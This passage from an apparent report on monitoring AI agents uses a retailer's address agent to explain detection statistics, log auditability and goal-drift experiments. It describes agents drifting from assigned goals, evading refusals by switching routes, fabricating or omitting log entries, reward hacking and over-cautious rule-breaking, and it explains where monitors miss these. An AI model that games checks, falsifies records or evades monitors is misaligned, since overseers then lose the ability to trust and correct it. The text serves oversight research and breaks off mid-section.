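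A key risk indicator can therefore cross its threshold without anything having gone wrong. The retailer might require its monitor to catch at least 90% of planted false notes if the agent is allowed to change more than 1,000 addresses a day without approval. The number of addresses would be the key risk indicator, and the detection rate would be the key control indicator. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that developers still struggle to quantify how capabilities relate to risk, so a precise pair of thresholds can rest on rough expert estimates.

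Few developers had published anything so specific by the end of 2025. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 criteria drawn largely from the proposal by Campos and colleagues. The median score was 18%, and scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because their thresholds used words such as "severe" with no measurable condition. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have closed much of the gap without new science. These scores assess published commitments, and a company's internal practice may be better or worse.

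The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* takes its method from intelligence agencies, which watch for signs of an approaching threat. It distinguishes indicators (behaviours that could in theory signal a loss of control) from indications (documented cases of those behaviours). The seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised acquisition of resources, competent pursuit of an unintended goal, and gradual drift in the model's behaviour.

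Six warning levels, from 0 to 5, describe how far the evidence has spread. At level 1, the behaviours appear only in research or controlled evaluations. Level 4 covers widespread incidents in real use, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment or measurable harm. The scale can help policymakers judge the state of the field, but it gives operators no numerical thresholds or false-alarm rates. Of the seven behaviours, unauthorised acquisition of resources is closest to something an operator could see in a log, because it includes gaining elevated permissions and copying data out. An operator would need to derive a signal for scheming separately, starting from a specific harmful event.

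### How much a signal should change an estimate

The strength of the link between a signal and a risk is the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(signal | risk) / P(signal | no risk)

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the signal when the risk has occurred, divided by the probability of seeing it when the risk has not. If the signal is an alert, these are the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. The monitor in the earlier table of 10,000 runs, with rates of 80% and 5%, has a ratio of 16. Multiplying the odds of harm before the alert by this ratio gives the odds afterwards. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so the signal provides no evidence, even if it appears in every harmful case.

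The absence of a signal has its own likelihood ratio, P(no signal | risk) / P(no signal | no risk). Necessary traces differ most from frequent ones in this ratio. A false note cannot enter memory without a write, so the numerator is zero. If a complete independent record shows no writes to memory between two and three o'clock, no false note entered during that hour. A write, however, gives the retailer almost no evidence of a false note. An agent that averages 4 notes an hour writes at least one in about 98% of normal hours, so the likelihood ratio for a write is about 1.02.

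Even when a trace often accompanies a risk, its presence can be much stronger evidence than its absence. Suppose a failed register lookup precedes 60% of false notes but occurs in 3% of hours without one. A failed lookup then has a likelihood ratio of 20, while its absence has a ratio of about 0.4. A retailer that sees no failed lookup should therefore be less suspicious, but could not rule out a false note.

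### One counter, two risks

The retailer can now calculate what its hourly count is worth. It assumes that notes arrive independently at a steady average rate, in which case the count follows a Poisson distribution. The probability of exactly k notes in an hour with a mean of λ is

P(k) = e^(−λ) λ^k / k!

The chance of an alert is the sum of the probabilities for 11 or more notes. In this invented example, the flood raises the mean from 4 to 12, and a single extra false note is treated as raising it from 4 to 5.

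| What happens in the hour | Mean number of notes | Chance of an alert | Likelihood ratio of an alert |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Normal work | 4 | 0.28% | |
| Flood of notes | 12 | 65% | about 230 |
| One extra false note | 5 | 1.4% | about 5 |

The count is strong evidence of a flood, but it is nearly useless for detecting a single false note, because about 98.6% of false notes would raise no alert. The remaining 1.4% is a slight overestimate of how many would. If the hour contains its normal notes plus exactly one more, the chance of an alert is about 0.8%. The lack of an alert lowers the odds of a false note by only about 1%.

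Lowering the threshold does not solve the problem. If the alert fired at 6 or more notes, the retailer would catch about 38% of hours with a false note, but it would also get false alarms in 21% of normal hours, or about five a day. The likelihood ratio would fall below 2. The number of notes barely depends on whether one of them is false, so the retailer needs a signal based on the notes' content, such as a contradiction with the postal register.

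The 0.28% figure also depends on the Poisson assumption. If the counts followed a normal distribution, the three-standard-deviation rule would give a false-alarm rate of about 0.13%, roughly half the Poisson figure. Real agents may also work in bursts. If one hour in fifty is busy, with a mean of 8 notes, the overall false-alarm rate rises to about 0.65%. The retailer should therefore count the alerts in a sample of hand-checked hours instead of relying on the formula.

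Thresholds also go out of date. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many AI applications depend on models that another company can update without notice. If an update made the agent write 6 notes an hour instead of 4, with no increase in harm, false alarms would rise to about 4.3% of hours, and the likelihood ratio for a flood would drop from 230 to about 15.

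AWS recommends measuring normal behaviour over two to four weeks and then updating that baseline regularly, every week for agents whose developers are still changing them. This would correct the threshold after a model update, but it can hide a slow change. If the agent's mean rose by half a note per hour each week, it would go from 4 to 12 in sixteen weeks, and the threshold would rise too. An attacker could exploit this, because a detector that keeps updating its baseline can come to treat an attack as normal. The retailer could keep the rolling baseline to catch sudden floods and compare it each month with a fixed baseline that a person has reviewed.

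### Why most alerts can be false

Most alerts in the table of 10,000 runs were false because the base rate was low. This can happen even with a likelihood ratio of 230. If floods occur in 1 hour in 10,000, the retailer can expect about 0.65 true alerts and 28 false ones over 10,000 hours. An alert therefore raises the probability of a flood more than two-hundredfold, but only from 0.01% to about 2%.

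*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) shows how badly this affects computer security. Its example is a small hypothetical computer network that produces 1,000,000 audit records a day. Two intrusions a day leave traces in about ten records each. If each group of ten records counts as one event, 2 of the day's 100,000 events are intrusions, a base rate of 0.002%.

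Harmless events outnumber intrusions here by about 50,000 to 1, so the false-alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate. Even a detector that catches every intrusion would need an extremely low false-alarm rate. At 1 false alarm per 100,000 harmless events, 66% of its alerts would be real. Lowering the detection rate to a more realistic 70% would reduce that share to 58%. Raising the false-alarm rate to 1 per 1,000 would reduce it to about 2%, even with perfect detection, and a security officer would face about 100 false alarms a day.

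Axelsson expected people to soon learn to ignore such a system. He had no experiments on security staff, so he relied on studies of operators in settings such as power stations and paper mills. His traffic figures are also assumptions. But the arithmetic holds for any system with the same rates, and it applies to agents whenever harm is rare and records are plentiful.

A false-alarm rate therefore means little without the number of real cases that the operator expects. Beznosov quotes Axelsson's advice to measure false alarms against the expected number of intrusions, rather than against the maximum possible number of false alarms. The number of agents also affects how alerts can be checked. A retailer with one agent would get about 25 false alarms a year, and an engineer could easily read the notes behind each one. A retailer with 1,000 such agents would get about 68 a day. The same share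 of its alerts would be real, but it would need a quicker way to check them.

When the base rate is low, acting on every alert and ignoring them all are both poor policies. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes policies that include a waiting time before the response. For example, the retailer could suspend the agent's writes only after alerts in two consecutive hours. If 1 pair of hours in 10,000 falls within a flood, and alerts in normal hours are independent of each other, about 84% of double alerts would be real.

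However, the retailer would catch only 43% of those floods and would always wait an extra hour. The independence assumption may also fail, because a harmless cause, such as a large batch of renamed streets, could raise the count for a whole afternoon. A second signal with different harmless causes would help more than a repeat of the first. The engineer could check in minutes whether the new notes contradict the postal register, which would distinguish a flood of wrong notes from a busy afternoon.

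### Signals for eight risks

The table applies the same reasoning to other risks from the retailer's agent. The last column gives a result, for example from a test with planted faults, that would count against the link between the risk and its signal. These links are proposals. Researchers have studied goal drift and false memories in controlled experiments, but the retailer would need to test each signal on its own agent.

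| Risk | Signal | Harmless causes of the same signal | Observation that would show the link is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pursues a different goal | Growing difference between the assigned goal and the recorded plan or actions | The retailer changed the instructions; an unusual batch needs a new plan | Runs with a deliberately changed goal score no higher than normal runs |
| The agent overwrites correct postcodes in bulk | Database writes per hour | A town renames its streets; the agent clears a backlog | Planted column errors change which postcodes the agent writes, but not how many |
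| A false note enters memory | New notes that contradict the postal register | The register really is out of date | Planted false notes produce no more contradictions than true ones |
| The agent tries to get round a restriction | Repeated attempts after a refusal | An expired password or a brief network fault triggers automatic retries | In known cases, agents switch to another route after a single refusal |
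| The agent gains more access than its task needs | New permissions on its account | An administrator prepares the account for a planned task | In known cases, agents use another account's password, so their own permissions stay the same |
| Customer data leaves the company | Unexpected outbound traffic | A software update; a supplier moves to a new internet address | Planted leaks travel through approved destinations in normal volumes |
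| The agent is stuck in a loop | The same tool call many times in a row | The agent is waiting for a slow job to finish | Known stuck runs change the wording of each call |
| Actions are missing from the agent's log | Difference between the agent's log and an independent record | Delayed delivery of log entries; clocks that disagree | Planted omissions disappear from both records |

The link between a risk and its signal can fail in two ways. Harmless causes may produce the signal so often that it is weak evidence of the risk, or the risk may occur without the signal. The retailer can find only the first problem by reviewing past alerts, so it needs ground truth to find the second.

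The retailer could better detect an agent trying to get round a restriction by counting the different routes it tries to the same refused object, instead of counting all its attempts. A program that retries automatically after a network fault usually sends the same request again, whereas an agent trying to get round a refusal may change the file path, use a different tool or look for another password. A count of attempts mixes the two and misses an agent that succeeds on its second try. Automatic retries would add nothing to a count of routes, so the threshold could be as low as two.

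A similar distinction applies to new permissions. If every change of access has to go through the authorization server and the server's log is complete, every new permission leaves an entry. A day without entries then shows that the agent's account gained no access through the server. The agent could still have found an administrator's password in a file and used it, which would leave no entry because the administrator's account already had the access. To detect this, the retailer would need a different signal, such as an administrator's account being used from the machine that runs the agent.

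## What audits and surveys of agent records find

Some of these signals depend on records that the retailer may not have. To find actions missing from the agent's log, for example, it must compare the log with an independent record. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *HEARSAY*, searched the source code of sixteen open-source agent frameworks for such a record and found none. In all sixteen, only the harness writes the record of its own runs.

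### What agent software records

Dai and colleagues examined whether an outsider could check the records of sixteen frameworks without trusting the program that wrote them. The frameworks are ready-made harnesses, mostly for coding agents, and include OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Thirteen keep no record that can be checked this way. The other three earn partial credit for an append-only log, in which the harness adds entries without changing earlier ones, but an outsider must still trust the harness to write the log correctly. On a finer scale for session records, fourteen of the sixteen got the lowest grade because they either keep no durable record or rewrite or delete their records in normal operation.

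A language model made these judgements and had to quote a file and line of code for each. A model from another vendor agreed on fifteen of the sixteen frameworks and found no independent record either. People re-checked only verdicts about other properties, such as automated tests, and agreed with 26 of 33. That is just below the 80% minimum Dai and colleagues had set, so the paper makes no claims about those properties. The finding about records therefore depends on two models' reading of the code, though anyone can look up the quoted lines.

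The audit covers the records the software supplies, and operators can add their own. The retailer's database can log every address change, whichever program made it, and the agent does not control that log. But the agent's memory is an ordinary file, so the retailer would probably have to build an independent record of changes to it.

Logs can also have gaps when nobody has tampered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call per reply. If the model sends three at once, SWE-agent rejects the reply, asks for a single call, and logs neither the reply nor the rejection. It rejected replies for this or one other reason in 19 of 28 runs with one model, yet each log looked complete. Dai and colleagues found that 33 (9%) of 365 unaltered records from five harnesses would mislead a reader, and nearly all of the 33 came from SWE-agent.

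### What a low auditability score means

Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *AgentRiskBOM*, looked at a wider range of evidence in 13 open-source agents, four of which are also among the sixteen frameworks. They described each agent in a bill of materials, a structured inventory of its tools, permissions, memory, approval steps and logs. A program then computed an auditability score out of 100 from six inputs:

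- which events the agent logs, such as prompts, tool calls and approvals
- whether the logs resist tampering
- how long the operator keeps them
- whether changes to the prompts are controlled
- whether the inventory includes hashes of the tool descriptions
- whether it states where the inventory itself came from

Average scores ranged from 21.0 for agents that retrieve documents before answering to 34.6 for coding agents. The paper gives no weights for the six inputs to the score, so two agents with the same score could be missing quite different evidence.

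A low score means that an investigator would probably struggle to reconstruct an incident. The score does not measure how much harm the agent does or how much its monitor misses, since an agent with no monitor could score 100. The scores also depend on what the inventories list. If an operator adds better logging to one of these agents, there would be more evidence than its score suggests, while an inventory that lists a log nobody keeps would inflate the score.

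Dutta and Moharir also report that their inventory makes 100% of the applicable risk categories visible, compared with 10.5% for an ordinary software inventory. They count a risk category as visible if the inventory has the fields a reviewer would need to notice that the risk applies. For poisoned memory, the fields cover how long the agent keeps its notes and whether it logs changes to them. A reviewer could use these fields to see that the retailer's agent is exposed to false notes, but not to find a false note.

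Another test introduced 33 changes to the inventories, such as removing an approval step or disabling a log, and the comparison tool identified all of them. An operator could use the comparison tool to catch a declared change before deployment, but it would miss a new tool that a developer gave the agent without updating the inventory.

### Why a hash chain can verify a false record

A hash chain exposes later edits to a log because the harness computes each entry's hash from the entry and the hash before it:

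hash(n) = H(entry(n), hash(n − 1))

Here H is the hash function. If someone edits entry 40 a week later, its stored hash will no longer match the one an auditor recomputes.

Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to aider, a coding harness, and made aider write false or incomplete records as it ran. Aider left out a model reply in 14 runs and added a statement the model had never made in another 14. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

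The hash chain worked as designed. The harness computes each hash from whatever it writes, so a missing reply isn't hashed and an invented statement gets a valid hash. The recomputed hashes all matched because nobody changed the entries afterwards. A valid chain is evidence that the entries haven't changed since the harness wrote them, if someone outside the harness holds a copy of the latest hash. Without that copy, the harness could edit an entry and recompute the chain.

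### What readers notice in a record

An experienced reader might still notice that something is wrong with a record. To test this, Dai and colleagues ran five harnesses on fourteen programming tasks. Eight tasks recreated failures from real production incidents, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. Each harness attempted each task twice, for at most seven minutes, for a total of 140 runs with Claude Sonnet 5 as the agent's model. Three models then read the records and answered questions about them, and human volunteers did the same for samples of the records.

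Given the agents' records, Claude Sonnet 5 named the fault in the software in 91% of runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 81% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 74%. Given only the final code, none of them named it in more than 17%. Five people also read one record each per task, and in 11 of the 14 tasks a majority of them named the fault. The records are useful for diagnosis, at least when they are accurate.

Dai and colleagues tested whether readers notice inaccurate records. They copied 115 records and omitted, rewrote, or fabricated one item in each copy. They then fixed obvious signs of editing until a model shown both the original and the altered copy could identify the altered one only 57.5% of the time, which is not significantly better than guessing. In the test itself, model readers saw the two versions in separate sessions, and each human reader saw only one of them.

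| Reader | Altered copies flagged | Clean originals flagged | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | about 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% | about 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% | about 2.4 |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% | about 4 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged the most altered copies, but its flags are the weakest evidence because it also flagged so many clean originals. Even Claude Sonnet 5 would be of limited use if only 1 record in 100 were altered, because only about 9% of its flags would be correct. People noticed 46% of fabrications, 35% of omissions and 25% of rewrites.

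Omissions are especially hard to detect because nothing in the record looks suspicious. Dai and colleagues asked two of the models whether aider's records were faithful. Claude Sonnet 5 called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest records. DeepSeek V4 Pro called 8 of the 14 incomplete records unfaithful, and 11 of 14 honest ones. Neither model could tell the two groups apart. Claude Sonnet 5 did much better on fabrications, flagging all 14 records that contained them. DeepSeek V4 Pro flagged 11 of those 14, the same number as among the honest records, so it could not tell those groups apart either.

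Models also overstated how much of their evidence was corroborated. Each model had to quote the passages that supported its answers and state whether each was corroborated, meaning that it came from something other than the agent's own words. Claude Sonnet 5 classed 87% of its quotations as corroborated, but a mechanical check of who wrote each passage found that 69% were. The figures were 96% and 41% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 94% and 48% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. If the retailer used such a model to review alerts, it should independently check any claim that a tool result confirms a finding.

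### How an independent record exposes alterations

Dai and colleagues then compared the harness's record with a ledger that the harness did not write and could not edit. One part of the ledger came from a logging proxy, a program that forwarded messages between the harness and the model and stored every request and reply. The other part came from a separate process that logged every program that started and every file that changed.

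A program compared the ledger with the harness's record. Text found only in the ledger indicated an omission, and text found only in the harness's record indicated a fabrication or a rewrite. The program looked for matching text and did not have to judge whether the record was plausible, so it could detect omissions that look natural to a reader.

In the strictest test, Dai and colleagues fixed all the matching rules before carrying out 84 new runs with GPT-5.5 on three of the harnesses. They altered 66 copies of the resulting records, and the program detected 64 of the alterations: 29 of 30 omissions, 16 of 17 rewrites and all 19 fabrications. The check for fabrications and rewrites flagged none of the 84 original records, which nobody had deliberately altered. The check for omissions correctly flagged 15 of them, because SWE-agent had dropped tool calls.

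In later tests on the other two harnesses under the same rules, the program performed similarly, reporting 52 of 56 alterations and raising no false alarms on 56 clean records. It raised no false alarms on 140 clean records overall, but the true rate could still be as high as about 2%. An operator with 10,000 runs a day might therefore face up to 200 false alarms daily and would need a longer trial before relying on this result.

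An earlier test shows how much the false-alarm rate depends on the program's exemptions. The program needs these because a harness legitimately writes some text that it never sends to the model, such as the output of its last tool call. Of 115 clean records from runs with a DeepSeek model, the program flagged 37 when it used only the exemptions that Dai and colleagues had named beforehand, and one after they added more. An operator who adopts this method should expect to tune it to the format of its own records and then test it on records not used for the tuning.

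The method has several blind spots. The one rewrite it missed was in a run's final tool output, which never went back to the model and so never passed through the proxy. If a harness gave the model the same false tool result that it wrote in its record, the proxy would also store the falsehood. Dai and colleagues set up this case, and the second log exposed the misreporting in all 11 runs where the harness had reported a failure as a success, because it contained the failure code the program had returned.

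They also asked a model that knew the rules to add fabrications the program would miss. The program caught all 65 attempts that used new text but missed all 35 that duplicated genuine text from the record. After a one-line change to the rules, it caught all 50 attempts in a second round, but the stricter rule also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness.

An operator who wants to hide something could rewrite the ledger. But the company that supplies the model keeps its own copy of every call, and Dai and colleagues found that all 708 calls from the 84 runs matched the ledger exactly. An auditor could therefore check the ledger against the supplier's copy, if the supplier keeps one and agrees to provide it.

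These results are strong evidence that comparing logs with an independent record can detect false or incomplete logs, but they do not give a detection rate for harm. If the retailer's agent overwrites a correct postcode and the harness logs the change faithfully, the two records agree and the comparison finds no error. The retailer still needs a signal for wrong postcodes, such as the share that do not match their street. The independent record makes that signal more trustworthy, because the retailer knows that the log used to compute it contains the writes that happened.

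### What developers say they lack

To measure how often its monitoring catches wrong postcodes, the retailer also needs ground truth, which some developers find hard to obtain. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers from different product teams who had all worked on reducing the risks of an agent for users. Each developer chose one risk their team had tried to reduce and mapped its causes, its consequences and the controls for both.

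Ten of the 35 described difficulty assessing risks. Their problems included defining correct answers, collecting enough realistic examples, and adapting general benchmarks to a specialised agent. The paper does not report how many of the ten lacked ground truth. One, who worked on a legal and compliance agent, said "there is almost no way to say that this is correct, this is incorrect". The address-correcting agent is easier to assess because the postal register supplies correct answers for most addresses.

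Thirteen developers said mature controls for agents did not yet exist. Seventeen worried that the controls they had were inconsistent, often because another language model did the checking. Such a checker can give different results from run to run and make the same kinds of mistake as the agent. Fifteen described limited ownership of risks that arose in other teams' components or fell outside their own role. Monitoring can have the same problem if one team writes the logs, another sets the threshold and nobody is responsible for finding out what the monitor misses.

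These figures are counts of people who raised a topic in an hour-long interview. Ten of the 35 developers said they lacked reliable assessments, but the other 25 may have had the same problem without mentioning it. All the developers came from one company and had experience addressing risks, so they may be better informed than most. Lee and colleagues warn against treating the interviews as representative. Interviews can help explain why a team has no detection rate, but these can't be used to estimate one because the developers only described their controls and nobody tested them.

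### What claimed coverage meant in older security tools

Buyers who have no detection rates may compare products by the threat categories vendors claim to cover. The computer-security industry has done this for years with ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods maintained by the MITRE Corporation. In *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, Virkud, Inam and colleagues (2024) examined what such claims meant for three commercial products that look for signs of attack on laptops and servers. The study used detection rules collected in October 2022 and covers older security tools, not AI agents.

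The version of the catalogue used in the study listed 191 techniques, and each product had at least one rule for 48% to 55% of them. For the two products with published risk ratings, coverage falls to about a quarter if only the rules their vendors rated high-risk are counted. A technique counts as covered whether a product has one rule for it or 142, the number Carbon Black had for its most heavily covered technique.

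To check whether the products used the categories the same way, Virkud and colleagues identified 37 specific threats, such as a piece of malware or a known software flaw, that at least two products had rules for. For 19 of these threats, no two products agreed on even one technique. The products agreed completely on only one threat.

Some of the disagreement arose because the rules covered different behaviour by the same attacker, but nearly identical rules could also carry different labels. Elastic and Splunk both had a rule for suspicious use of a program that looks up internet addresses, and the two differed by a single option. Elastic labelled the behaviour as remote control of the machine, while Splunk labelled it as theft of data. An analyst's conclusion about an attacker's aim could therefore depend on which product raised the alert.

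Products that claim the same category therefore do not consistently detect the same behaviour. Virkud and colleagues conclude that coverage is a poor measure of what a product can detect, and MITRE itself advises against using the catalogue as a checklist. A cyber-risk company nevertheless told the researchers that some customers took 90% coverage to mean "90% secure". No product had a rule for 53 of the techniques. The researchers judged the known detection methods ineffective for 21 of these, often because they would cause too many false alarms, so full coverage might even make a product worse.

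Virkud and colleagues compared the rules' text and labels without running any attacks, so their study cannot show which product detects more attacks. The categories now in use for AI agents could cause the same confusion. Two suppliers might both tell the retailer that they cover memory poisoning, even though one counts new notes per hour and the other checks each note against the postal register. By the earlier calculation, the first supplier's method would miss about 99% of single false notes. The retailer could discover this by planting false notes and counting the alerts, but not by comparing the suppliers' lists of categories.

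## Experiments that measure goal drift

Researchers who study goal-state drift build tasks in which two goals require opposite actions. They push the agent from one goal towards the other and measure which goal its actions serve. They do this because an agent has no single record of the goal it is actually pursuing, so a changed goal is harder to plant than a false note, which a tester can write into the memory file.

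### Where a monitor could look for the goal

If the retailer's agent started trying to empty its queue instead of getting addresses right, a monitor could look for the change in the agent's written plan or memory, its actions, or the model's internal activity.

The goal an agent writes down is the easiest for a monitor to check. If the agent writes "clear the queue by noon", the monitor can compare that with the retailer's instructions. But the agent may also copy "correct every address" into each new plan while marking doubtful addresses as corrected without checking them. *Human Society-Inspired Approaches to Agentic AI Security* (Abuadbba, Sultan et al., 2026) describes a related attack in which prompts or small memory edits change an agent's objective while it still appears helpful. The paper's framework is conceptual and does not measure how often this happens.

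An agent's actions show what it did, but not why. An agent that skips the postal register to save time leaves the same record as one that can't use the register's search tool. The record may also omit facts that determine whether an action served the goal. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that has to update a service and can reach it only through an alias, a name that points to the service. If someone has pointed the alias at a different service, the agent takes the same steps but updates the wrong one. A monitor that reads only those steps cannot rule out drift, although it could be right most of the time.

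A model produces each token (a word or part of a word) from layers of numbers called activations. A probe is a small program that reads a property from these numbers. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026), a probe could describe a model's next sub-goal several tokens before the model began to act on it. But the model kept recomputing its sub-goal instead of carrying it forward, so such a probe reads the sub-goal at a given moment and could miss a slow change in the overall goal.

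Probes also need access to the model's internals, so they can't be used on models hosted by another company, as *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) points out. *DriftNet* (2026) cites a study in which probes' near-perfect scores for detecting malicious text could come from incidental features of the test data.

### A trading agent with two goals

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) uses agents' actions to measure drift. The agents manage a simulated investment fund. Their standing instructions include a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Each quarter, the agent receives a budget and a list of stocks with growth forecasts, looks up the companies' emissions, and buys or sells. The fast-growing companies are the heavy emitters, so an investment can serve profit or low emissions, but not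 both.

In one setting, the agent faces 30 quarters of pressure towards the competing goal. It reads news of rivals' success and emails from unhappy clients, but nobody tells it to change its goal. In another setting, the agent is instructed to first maximise profit until the fund reaches $5 billion, then minimise emissions. The profit phase lasts between 2 and 64 quarters, and the agent has to notice for itself when the phase ends. Arike and colleagues score the next 10 quarters, with or without added pressure.

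An agent can drift by buying the wrong stocks or by failing to sell the ones it already has. The score for drift through action is

GD_actions = max(0, φ_b − φ_e)

where φ is the share of the available budget that the agent invests in stocks that serve its assigned goal. The subscript e marks the test run, and b marks a baseline run in which the agent has the same goal but starts with no holdings and faces no pressure. If the agent invests 80% of its budget in the right stocks in the baseline run and 60% in the test run, the score is 0.2.

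The score for drift through inaction is

GD_inaction = max(0, ψ_e − ψ_b)

where ψ is the share of the final portfolio that remains in stocks that served the temporary goal. Both scores run from 0 to 1. Subtracting the baseline keeps ordinary poor stock-picking from counting as drift.

The paper prints the full record of one financial quarter from a run, which is enough to calculate both scores by hand. By this point, the agent should be minimising emissions. It has $21.30 million to spend and puts $10.65 million into two renewable-energy companies. It tries to put the rest into two heavy emitters, but neither is for sale that quarter. So φ_e is 10.65 / 21.30, or 0.50. If the baseline agent had invested its whole budget in low-emission stocks, φ_b would be 1 and the action score for the quarter would be 0.50.

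After these purchases, the agent holds $348.0 million in heavy emitters and $289.3 million in low-emission companies, so ψ_e is 348.0 / 637.3, or about 0.55. If the run ended there and the baseline agent held no heavy emitters, the inaction score would be 0.55. (The published scores cover the whole evaluation phase and average 20 runs.)

In the same quarter, the agent wrote that the fund was adhering to its priority of minimising emissions, but a few lines later its investment plan proposed spending half the budget on heavy emitters. A monitor that checked only the first statement would have detected no goal drift.

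### What the 2025 agents did

Arike and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. When the instructions simply stated the goal, the models' action scores under pressure ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the low-emissions goal. Adding that this was the agent's "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly in every case. However, the baseline runs always used this stronger wording, so the scores for the plain instructions reflect both the pressure and the weaker instruction.

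Switching back from a temporary goal was harder, even with the stronger wording. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of 16 quarters, or about 15,000 tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never had an action score above zero in 240 runs, although its longest profit phase took about 86,000 tokens. Drift through inaction was consistently larger than drift through action. Without added pressure, Claude 3.5 Haiku nearly always bought the right stocks, but it kept more of the wrong ones as the profit phase grew longer, so a monitor that watched only its purchases would have missed this drift.

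To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with a single repeated token of the same total length. Most drift scores fell sharply, so length alone does not explain the drift. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random sentences, drift rose with the number of replacements. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour. Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. All 20 runs for a given model and phase length continued from the same recorded profit phase, so they provide less independent evidence than 20 runs with separate histories would.

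Each agent was also asked to state its goal at the end of the run. The answers usually matched the scores. After the longest profit phases without pressure, however, GPT-4o drifted more than Claude 3.5 Haiku on both scores but stated a drifted goal less often.

### Which findings held for newer models

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading task with seven newer model versions, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used a score that an agent can bring back to zero by correcting its portfolio:

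GD_t = 0.5 − 0.5 × (A − M) / T

Here A is the money in stocks that serve the assigned goal at time t, M is the money in stocks that oppose it, and T is the total. If all the money is invested, the score equals the share in stocks that oppose the goal, which is about 0.55 for the portfolio above.

Under pressure alone, the newer models showed no drift over 30 quarters apart from minor fluctuations, while GPT-4o mini drifted under the same conditions. Most of the newer models also adapted well to a change of goal, although Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised the new goal but did not fully follow it.

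The tendency to copy earlier behaviour did persist. Menon and colleagues took a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted for 30 quarters and had newer models each continue it for 10 more. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered. When the inherited run included a temporary goal lasting 32 quarters, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift. The others typically invested new money correctly but did not sell the old holdings, so they continued to drift through inaction.

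Some of this apparent drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini did much better when the prompt specified that the budget included existing holdings. Results also varied by task. In a simulated emergency room, the agent had to put insured patients first despite pressure to treat the sickest first. Its score was the share of possible ordering mistakes it made. After taking over a drifted run under pressure, every newer model except Qwen3-235B recovered well.

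Each trading experiment used 10 runs and each emergency-room experiment used 5, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking of models may not hold for their successors. The takeover result still matters to an operator that upgrades its model. If the retailer gave a new model the old agent's unfinished session, the new model might continue the old agent's mistakes.

### Coding agents that drift towards caution

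*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents kept following a fixed rule over twelve programming tasks in a row. One rule was to export user records without anonymising them. In some runs, the code contained comments with arguments for doing the opposite of the rule. After each task, a program searched the new code for a pattern that showed whether the agent had followed the rule, such as the setting that turns anonymisation on.

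GPT-5 mini followed the rule on raw records when there were no comments, but broke it almost every time when the comments argued for privacy. Another rule required it to skip a repeated login check to save time. When comments favoured security, it was breaking that rule in every run by the ninth task. When the rules favoured security, the agents rarely drifted. Grok Code Fast 1 was an exception on privacy, where comments about data quality led it to export personal data against a privacy rule.

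Many of the highest drift scores therefore came from agents that disobeyed by acting more cautiously than instructed. An operator may still want to know about this, because an attacker could use a fake security warning to make the agent ignore legitimate instructions. The score measures disobedience, but the harm depends on what the agent was told to do and what it did instead.

Pattern matching also cannot distinguish deliberate disobedience from a mistake. One rule required the agent to write test passwords into the code, so an agent that forgot them received the same score as one that left them out on purpose. Even without comments against this rule, GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 broke it more often as the tasks went on. A language model used to look for deliberate violations did not confirm this increase, and Saebo and colleagues suggest that the agents may simply have failed to follow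 the rule. They still found pattern matching more reliable overall, because the language model recognised intent inconsistently.

### What internal activity adds

Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, tested whether an agent's internal activity can predict its next action. They studied reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the intended task. The retailer's agent would be reward hacking if it marked unchecked addresses as corrected. They trained versions of a Qwen model on harmless examples, examples of reward hacking, or mixtures of the two. Each version then played a text-based household game with added ways to cheat, such as choosing an easy grader.

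A classifier converted the model's activations into a reward-hacking score between 0 and 1 for each token. A statistical model then used summaries of these scores to predict whether the agent's next action would be risky. The risk label came from that action in the game, so it was independent of the monitor. A broad label covered any bad action, including invalid moves and moves that undid progress, and applied to 3,878 of 7,322 steps (53%). A narrow label covered only explicit cheating and applied to 184 steps (2.5%).

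Wilhelm and Kao compared the activation score with two additions: entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about its next token, and context, such as the step number, the previous action and whether a way to cheat was available. The table shows the results when the monitor flags the riskiest 20% of steps. The last column is calculated from their figures.

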